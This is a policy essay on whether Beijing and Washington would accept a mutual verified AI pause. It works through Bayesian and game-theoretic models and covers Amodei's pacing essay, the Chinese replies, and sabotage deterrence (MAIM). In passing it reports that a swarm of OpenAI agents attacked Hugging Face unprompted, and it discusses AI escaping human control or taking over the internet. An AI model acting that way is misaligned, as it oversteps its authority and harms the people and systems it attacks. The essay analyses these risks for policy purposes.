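Analysts may agree on what Beijing said but disagree about why. Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to fit new evidence into what they already believe, and to see a rival as more unified and coordinated than it is. An American might take a ministry's warning, a city's subsidy for data centres and a company's new model as parts of one plan, even if the people behind them had never spoken.

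Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how governments judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and America's view of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. In all three, leaders relied heavily on their existing beliefs and on impressions from meeting the other side, including tone of voice and mood. Theories of costly signals predict that they would pay most attention to acts that a hostile state would avoid. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances. Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped transform his view of Soviet intentions, but his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never changed his mind, despite Gorbachev's concessions. Carter's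 secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, considered the Soviets merely opportunistic, even after the invasion of Afghanistan.

Intelligence services mostly judged intentions by counting weapons. In April 1938 the British Chiefs of Staff estimated from Germany's rate of expansion that it would not be ready for war before January 1942, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. American intelligence analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to predict future forces and then using those predicted forces to infer intentions. Leaders often made little use of such reports. Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, said he had to allow that the president, having met the Soviet leader, might understand him better than the agency did.

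In a dispute over an AI pause, American intelligence agencies would probably look first at data centres and Huawei's chip output, while a president might rely on how Xi came across at a summit. The two could easily reach opposite conclusions.

Yarhi-Milo does not ask which observers were right. She studies only observers who served Western democracies and judged undemocratic rivals, because the available records of other governments are too limited for similar study. Chinese leaders may judge Americans differently, though it would be surprising if they had no prior beliefs or ignored personal impressions.

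### How much one piece of evidence should count

Bayes's rule shows how far new evidence should change a belief. Let H be the hypothesis that China's leaders would accept a mutual verified pause, and E a piece of evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)].

The following numbers are invented. An analyst starts by thinking that H has a 20 percent chance of being true. Xi then warns that AI could escape human control. The analyst thinks there was an 80 percent chance of such a warning if the leaders would accept a pause, and a 60 percent chance if they would not, since leaders have many other reasons to give one. The probability of H becomes

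(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.64 = 25 percent.

Now suppose that, instead of giving a warning, Beijing offers to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres. The analyst thinks there was a 30 percent chance of this if the leaders would accept a pause, but only a 2 percent chance if they would not. The probability of H rises from 20 percent to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8) = 0.06 / 0.076 = 79 percent.

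The offer is stronger evidence that leaders are willing, even though willing leaders were much less likely to make it than to give the warning. They were 15 times as likely as unwilling leaders to make the offer, but only a third more likely to give the warning.

Counting warnings in speeches is a poor way to measure whether China's leaders would accept a pause, because the warnings aren't independent. Chinese officials are supposed to repeat the leadership's line once it exists, so a second warning is almost certain whether or not the leaders would accept a pause, and it should hardly change the estimate. Ten independent warnings would raise the probability of acceptance from 20 to 82 percent, even though each is weak evidence by itself.

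The 79 percent figure depends mostly on the assumption that unwilling leaders would make the offer only 2 percent of the time. They might make it for propaganda, expecting Washington to refuse. If they did so 10 percent of the time, the offer would raise the probability only to 43 percent.

The leaders might accept a pause because they were behind and wanted the Americans to stop. Even a convincing offer to pause would therefore not show that they feared superintelligence, or that fear would hold them back if the Americans kept going.

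### Silence, refusal and projection

If Beijing never offers inspections, the analyst should become only slightly more doubtful. In the first version of the example, willing leaders make no offer 70 percent of the time and unwilling ones 98 percent of the time, so silence lowers the probability of H from 20 to 15 percent. Willing leaders might keep quiet because they are still debating the matter in private or want Washington to move first.

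A refusal is also only weak evidence that China's leaders would reject every mutual verified pause. Leaders willing to accept one might still reject a particular American proposal because they distrusted the president, disliked the inspection terms or hoped for a better offer. Suppose willing leaders would refuse the first proposal 60 percent of the time and unwilling ones 95 percent of the time. A refusal would then lower the probability that the leaders are willing from 20 to 14 percent. If Beijing then refused proposals that met each of its stated objections, the evidence that its leaders were unwilling would be much stronger.

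The likelihoods come from the analyst's own picture of how Chinese leaders think, which leaves room for projection. People who fear superintelligence may assume that any well-informed ruler would fear it too, and that only a frightened one would warn about it. If they put the chance of a warning at 80 percent from willing leaders and 20 percent from unwilling ones, Xi's warning raises the probability of H to 50 percent. Someone who thinks Beijing mainly uses talk of safety to slow its rivals might reverse the original figures, with a 60 percent chance from willing leaders and 80 percent from unwilling ones. The same warning then lowers the probability to 16 percent, even though both analysts have applied Bayes's rule correctly.

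More evidence of the same kind may only deepen the split between observers who disagree about a government's motives. They would do better to write down, before the next speech or summit, what they expect from leaders with each motive, so that they can't adjust the likelihoods afterwards to suit their conclusions. Bayes's rule requires people to become at least slightly less confident when evidence counts against their view, but some, like Weinberger and Vance, would still not change their minds at all.

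Chinese analysts can also assume that other countries work like their own. An analyst used to companies that answer to the Party might take Anthropic's call for coordinated pacing as a move by Washington, even though the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

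## How governments have answered calls to slow AI

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development worldwide and asked Washington to keep advanced chips away from China. Officials in Beijing and Washington criticised the essay within days. Governments had largely ignored earlier calls to slow down, which had come mostly from scientists and campaigners.

### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

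In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but no government imposed a moratorium.

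The institute's statement of October 2025 went further. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. They included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. Neither was speaking for the Chinese government. Their signatures show that prominent Chinese scientists could support a ban in public, but give little indication of whether any leader agreed with them.

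In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made the more modest request that the US government build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP recommends that American officials use their talks with China to prepare verification measures, so that an agreement would be possible if both governments later wanted one.

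### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI down. AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet in six to twelve months.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. Pacing means that companies take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. The plan has three steps:

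1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as the American non-profit METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

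OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) points out that Musk gave up nothing by saying this.

The essay also urged the US government to refuse to sell China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, and to act against smuggling and the renting of data centres abroad. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States and the world, because Chinese projects would either run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent or avoid them and allow China to dominate democracies militarily. As Bauschard (2026) summarises in *The Race to What?*, this means democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects.

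Amodei wants an extra year or two, which he thinks could greatly reduce the danger, but DeepSeek's researchers estimate the American lead at three to six months. The rest of the time would have to come from a longer lead or from Chinese cooperation. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they also give Beijing a reason not to cooperate.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself in the essay by warning that AI could escape human control while treating Chinese AI as a weapon that the Chinese state would control. The criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei considers both possibilities. But if Chinese AI is as likely to escape as American AI, Beijing has its own reason to slow down, and Amodei offers it little in return for doing so.

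### The Chinese replies

Press accounts differ over which Chinese ministry answered Amodei. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) attributes the harshest comment, that the essay was "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", to the commerce ministry, in remarks that *Global Times* carried on Monday 14 September. The same day, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told a press conference that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development.

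Guo's reply is the better documented of the two because it comes from a named official at a public event. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in *Global Times* two days later, quotes Guo but nobody from the commerce ministry. The "hegemony" line has no named speaker, so it is less certain that a ministry said it. If the commerce ministry did, it was probably objecting to the chip restrictions, which fall within its responsibilities. Guo's answer was milder and more general, criticising the tone of the American debate without saying whether China would ever slow down.

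*Global Times* also gathered experts who were suspicious of the whole debate. According to Qi, they argued that the Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse both aim to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved and wanted everyone else to slow down "while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the companies were looking for an excuse because their huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

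This argument is hard to disprove because, on its terms, American acceleration and American restraint are both containment. Still, the suspicion has some basis. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper urging policymakers to tighten limits on China's access to computing power while there was still time to "lock in" the American lead. A reader who remembered that paper could reasonably see the September essay as another way to the same goal.

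Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who favours technical exchanges with the Americans, told *Global Times* that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Another commentator, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's limits on military use of its models as "a carefully constructed protective layer" around deep ties with the US military. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over those limits suggests that they are real, but Beijing would need evidence from someone other than Anthropic to be sure.

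None of these commentators speaks for the Party leadership, and *Global Times* ranks low in official authority. They mostly objected to who was asking and what else the Americans wanted. Ma came closest to rejecting a slowdown in any form, predicting that no company would really carry one out. That prediction is about trust, and inspections could test it.

### American distrust

American officials make the same prediction about China. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice-President J.D. Vance whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Three months earlier, Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". China signed the summit's declaration on inclusive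 and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

On 15 September 2026 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they built but thought it important to stay ahead. Both men argued against a halt that China did not share, and neither ruled out a mutual one, although Johnson's confidence in self-regulation suggests he saw little need for it.

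President Donald Trump went further. On a visit to Ireland he rejected pacing as a gift to China and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the idea. On 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Eight days later he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. If Trump doesn't believe in the danger, a mutual pause would give him little he wants, even if China complied fully. In the terms of the assurance game, he would rank getting ahead above mutual restraint, so trusting China would not change his choice.

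Johnson and Ma each expect the other's country to exploit a slowdown. Amodei shares some of Johnson's worry, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down too.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

American and Chinese officials kept talking while they criticised the essay. Trump had visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments discussed AI guardrails and announced new channels for dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how useful these channels would be. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, notes that the governments signed nothing and that American chips licensed for China were still not shipping in September.

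By July the United States and China were planning another round of talks. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* cites a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race.

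Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York in the week of the September summit. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The meeting was their first dialogue on AI in Trump's second term. Their diplomats and security officials had held an earlier one in Geneva in May 2024, although China's commerce ministry called the 2026 meeting the first. Officials who also negotiate on trade ran the 2026 dialogue, which may make it easier to exchange concessions on chips for concessions on safety, but could also lead them to use safety as leverage in trade talks.

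On 23 September Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's promises. Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-sponsored World AI Cooperation Organization, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

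The next morning, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is. That is China's position also." Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders did differ, but Xi did not ask either country to develop AI more slowly, so Trump may have been partly right about China's position. A government can want to keep AI under human control and also want to build more powerful models as fast as that control allows.

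China's official summary of the talks was also cautious. It said Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Preventing misuse, which means people using AI to do harm, does not require a pause.

On 26 September the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House added that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". We can't infer from this whether they fear machines that outperform humans, because the new term covers existing AI.

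Joining a channel for reporting AI incidents reveals little about a government's intentions, because the channel doesn't limit anyone's development, but using it would reveal more. If an unreleased model escaped from an American laboratory and Washington told Beijing within hours, Washington would be admitting a failure it might have been able to hide. A government that repeatedly made such reports would give its rival some reason to believe what it says about other things.

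Trump's position was no clearer in November, when the two leaders met again. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared on 19 November. A day later, News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported a much friendlier message about joint safety rules. The two reports are compatible if Trump objects to a global regulator but would accept bilateral rules with Xi. But Washington's new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies also took effect on 19 November. Looser chip controls had been one of Xi's main requests in September.

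### Britain and Russia

Britain has proposed a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes China, the United States and Russia, so all three would take part in the talks. The compact as Burnham announced it would not require a pause, though independent checks could later help to verify one.

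Russia matters less at the frontier because none of the leading models are Russian. President Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on AI came in 2017, when he told students that whoever led in it would rule the world. He added that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge. A leader who believed this might support a pause that stopped the Americans and the Chinese, but Russia has little frontier development to give up in return.

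### What the refusals do and don't show

Neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have formally offered the other a mutual verified pause, so nobody can cite a public refusal by China. MIRI's draft treaty comes from a private research group and Amodei's plan from a company, and the incident channel and the Manchester Compact would not limit what companies train. Officials may have discussed something stronger in private.

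What Chinese officials and commentators criticised in September was a plan in which American companies would slow down as far as their lead allowed while Washington kept chips from Chinese ones. Leaders who would welcome a mutual verified pause would probably have criticised that plan too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 90 percent chance of such criticism from leaders willing to accept a mutual pause and a 95 percent chance from unwilling ones. An analyst who had put the probability that they were willing at 20 percent should then lower it only to

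(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.94 = 19 percent.

The same test applies to the American refusals. Johnson's statement is weak evidence for a similar reason, since an American who would welcome a mutual pause might still oppose stopping alone. Trump's "sick conspiracy" remark is stronger evidence, because he was rejecting the reason for slowing down as well as the terms. If a president willing to accept a mutual pause had a 20 percent chance of saying such a thing and an unwilling one had a 60 percent chance, a Chinese analyst who initially thought it 20 percent likely that Trump was willing should lower that estimate to about 8 percent. Trump's friendlier remarks in November should raise the estimate only slightly, because they committed him to nothing.

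This does not show that Beijing is secretly willing. The Chinese government could have made its own offer, and it had a good opportunity when Xi visited the White House during an American debate about slowing down. Its silence is some evidence of reluctance. But even leaders who wanted a pause would have had reason to keep quiet if they expected Trump to refuse, or to treat the offer as an admission that China was losing.

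### What Washington could offer

American analysts disagree about what would bring China to an agreement. The Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to use the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore pacing. This would require little of either government and might show whether both mean the same thing by "loss of control", but not whether either would give anything up.

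Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, written with Simon Goldstein, argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling trade to bring about a mutual one. The trust threshold helps to show when such a threat might work. With the payoffs of the worked example (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0), Beijing needs to be two-thirds sure that Washington will keep the pause. If the threat makes a mutual race less attractive and lowers P to 1, the threshold falls to

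p* = (1 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (1 − 0)) = 50 percent.

But if Beijing expects the restrictions to continue after it agrees to a mutual pause, the pause is also worth less to it. If that value, R, falls from 4 to 3, the level of trust Beijing needs rises to 100 percent, and below 3 no level of trust is enough. The threat can therefore help only if Beijing believes that Washington will lift the restrictions once the pause begins. This is the weakest part of Amodei's plan, because he calls for chip controls without saying what China could do to end them.

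Pressure can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI. As the American lead grew, Beijing could decide it had to act before it was too late, as other governments have when a rival grew stronger. Salib's threat would have to be strong enough to make racing unattractive, but not so strong that an attack looked better than racing or pausing.

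The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then trying very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the American lead would run out long before then.

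Amodei rejected this course on 30 November, in a second essay that called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. To Chinese readers, the most prominent American advocate of slowing down had now ruled out the larger step that might have convinced them he was sincere.

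An American pause would also answer the demand in CCTV's post that Washington first show its rules can bind its own companies. In the summer the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. That shows the administration can get a company to withdraw a product, but not that it can stop the company from training the next one in private. A government-ordered halt of two or three months, with Chinese observers in the largest data centres, would be much better evidence that it can. The halt would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, since in Gan's model a rival six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped.

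## What a government may fear from AI and what each fear predicts

If American laboratories paused AI development for two or three months while Chinese observers watched, Beijing's response would depend partly on what its leaders feared. Leaders who feared American power might use the time to catch up, while those who feared that nobody could control AI might pause too. Leaders who mainly feared their own citizens might consider the pause irrelevant to them. People who say that fear of AI will restrain a government often fail to distinguish these fears from one another, or from a fourth, that a country that falls behind in AI will become poorer and weaker.

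### What the rulers would lose, and to whom

Rulers who fear a rival's lead in AI expect to lose their independence to a foreign government. They assume the rival's AI will obey its owners, and they worry about how those owners will use it. Rendall and colleagues note that Trump has expressed the hopeful side of this view: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such rulers would develop AI quickly and hide their progress. They might still want a treaty, especially if they were behind, but they would demand strong proof that the rival had stopped.

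If humans lost control of AI, rulers would lose power to the AI itself, and so would everyone else. It would matter much less whose laboratory had built it, so rulers who fear this have reason to slow their own research and even to help their rivals with safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues want governments to similarly share methods of alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

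Rulers may fear losing office to people in their own country, such as protesters, generals or the heads of AI companies. They can deal with protesters by controlling which AI the public may use, while research continues. A treaty with a foreign power wouldn't help much against these domestic threats.

A government may also fear a slower decline, in which it would lose markets and influence to richer countries, and its rulers would perhaps lose their jobs to voters or party colleagues who blamed them. Such a government would want factories and hospitals to adopt AI quickly, and might welcome open-weight models for that reason. It would also sell technology abroad if that were profitable. The United States for a time let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington was not consistently racing. A government that expected the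 first country with superintelligence to rule the others would hardly have allowed those sales. The tighter chip rules of November 2026 fit the fear of a rival's lead much better.

| Main fear | Development speed | Secrecy | Treatment of companies | Open-weight release | Interest in a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's lead | Fast | High | Money, state direction and protection from spies | Hold back the best models | Only with strong verification |
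| Loss of control | Slow for the most dangerous research | Low for safety methods | Safety tests and power to halt training | Forbid for the most dangerous models | High, even with an enemy |
| Domestic actors | Little change | High towards the public | Content rules and checks on loyalty | Restrict at home | Low |
| Decline | Fast, especially in adoption | Low | Subsidies and light rules | Welcome if it spreads use | Only if it protects growth |

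Some policies fit more than one fear. A government might require tests before a model's release because it feared losing control of the model or because it feared its own citizens. How it treats a powerful model that no citizen will use is better evidence, since a government that feared only its citizens would have no reason to care about such a model. Subsidies fit both fear of a rival and fear of decline, but a government worried only about decline has little reason to keep its progress secret.

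### How each fear moves the trust threshold

The worked example valued a mutual pause at R = 4, racing alone at T = 3, a mutual race at P = 2 and pausing alone at S = 0, which gave a trust threshold of

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)) = 2/3.

If pausing alone means subjection to the rival, S might fall to −4. The threshold then rises to

p* = (2 + 4) / (1 + 6) = 6/7, or about 86 percent.

If any race probably ends in loss of control, winning it is worth little. With T = 1, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold falls to

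p* = (1 − 0) / (3 + 1) = 1/4.

Fear of superintelligence can make a government much harder to persuade to pause if it fears whoever owns the AI, or much easier if it fears the AI itself.

If a government fears domestic misuse that censorship can handle, the threshold stays at two-thirds. The government has to censor existing models whether or not anyone pauses, so censorship lowers its payoff by the same amount in all four outcomes. The formula uses only differences between payoffs, so that amount cancels out.

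Fear of decline can make even a mutual pause less attractive, because everyone gives up some growth. If R falls from 4 to 3.5, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

A government can also have the first two fears at once. With T = 1, P = 1 and S = −4, the threshold is 5/8, only slightly below where it started. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives a reason to think S = −4 is too low here. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces. If so, a state that lost control of it would be in as much danger as a state whose enemy had it. Leaders who accepted this would expect a rival that raced alone to bring disaster on itself as well as everyone else, so S would rise towards P. If S equalled P, the threshold would be zero, and pausing would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did.

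*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this change with two states that each choose to race or pause. It sets the value of a safe win at 1 and the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 15 percent, a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. The cost of catastrophe, C, can exceed 1. When C is low, both states race, and when it is very high, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, there is often a range where each state pauses only if it expects the other to. There can also be a range where the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

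By these figures, fear must be strong to stop a race by itself. Take a government that would certainly win if it raced and lose everything, a payoff of 0, if it paused. Racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, so the government will race unless it thinks catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. Someone who expects human extinction may easily think so, but someone who imagines a serious accident may not. The decision therefore depends on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived harm is rising, though most of their evidence comes from scientists and the public.

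### The triple risk of racing

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues ask what a government that fears its rival would gain by racing. It might lose anyway. Racing would also make war more likely, partly because armed forces would automate more decisions and have less time to think in a crisis. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems had been hacked. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where China and the United States might fight even without an AI race. A race would also make loss of control more likely by taking time and money from safety research, encouraging secrecy and making it harder for the two countries to work together on alignment.

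Rendall and colleagues also respond to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. They object that this plan assumes China would not attack first, that the United States could then make China accept its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses, and that an American president would want to use the lead for safety.

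Even so, the paper quotes a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

### From fear of a rival to sabotage

A government that fears a rival's lead and doubts it can win a race may try to wreck the rival's project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents from nuclear programmes: the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's, the United States and Israel attacked Iran's with malicious software, and the United States did the same to North Korea's. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear power might go further and strike American data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They reason that an attack is unlikely only if the rivals don't understand what superintelligence means, don't know about the project, or think they can still win the race.

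In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang is now Meta's AI chief. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate and defend it, the argument has roughly five steps:

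1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to use that power peacefully, so they would risk a conflict to stop the project.
3. They could see the project coming.
4. They could stop it or set it back, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary.
5. Knowing all this, states would hold back from such projects.

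Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that anyone could get far ahead, because AI may improve too gradually and a follower could steal the leader's model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI does all the research, a lead of a few months could become enormous.

The second step requires leaders to take superintelligence seriously enough to risk a war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless, and think leaders are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

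### Whether anyone could see the threat in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold disputes the third step. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The United States might attack China for stockpiling chips meant for an ordinary cloud service, or miss a new kind of model that was dangerous. Each side would also know that the other might panic, which would give both a reason to strike first.

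False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Let the chance that a rival is close to superintelligence be 5 percent, and let analysts raise the alarm in 90 percent of real cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. These numbers are invented. After an alarm, the probability that the threat is real is

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) = 32 percent,

so about two attacks in three would hit a harmless project.

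Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja want them. But David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that the argument is circular if a state has to threaten sabotage to get inspectors in, but needs inspections to tell when it should carry out the threat.

### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks's main red line is a huge number of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without human involvement. Laboratories will probably approach it gradually as AI takes over more of their work, so a rival may never find a moment that clearly justifies an attack. Abecassis adds that a state that waits until the research is fully automated will have almost no time left to act.

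Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have suggested that the United States might respond to a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody seems willing to test the threat. The argument is fair for attacks on power grids, because everyone recognises them as hostile, but it is weaker for AI research, which most people regard as normal business.

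Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. That would be easier to monitor but would delay some of AI's benefits for longer.

### Whether sabotage would deter or escalate

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and Abecassis notes that the Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its AI programme under threat of sabotage loses about as much as it would in the attack, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails.

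Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project. It could push a rival towards less dangerous research, or force it to spend money on defences. They are probably right, but these benefits are much smaller than preventing superintelligence.

The threat could become more effective if it included wider attacks, but those could start a war. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the problem with nuclear deterrence. Let π be the chance that a first nuclear strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of trying. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

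(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 910 to justify a strike that has a 10 percent chance of working, but only about 12 if the chance is 90 percent. Nuclear powers can therefore wait as long as their weapons would survive an attack. In an AI race, a state that waits may have no way to retaliate once its rival has superintelligence, and it also suffers if the rival loses control of that system.

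Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison misses the point, because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance rather than retaliating afterwards. But the state whose project was attacked could still retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to that of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would ignore China's threat. The danger could also grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if laboratories became very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles would be left.

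MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep the peace. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an unregulated race would create many of the same dangers. But the stable version of their plan needs inspections and agreed limits, which are also most of what a verified pause needs. Scher and colleagues put the threat of force into their draft treaty for this reason. They would allow narrow airstrikes only after diplomacy failed, and require them to stop once the danger was gone. They think writing these terms down would make the threat of force clearer and harder to misuse.

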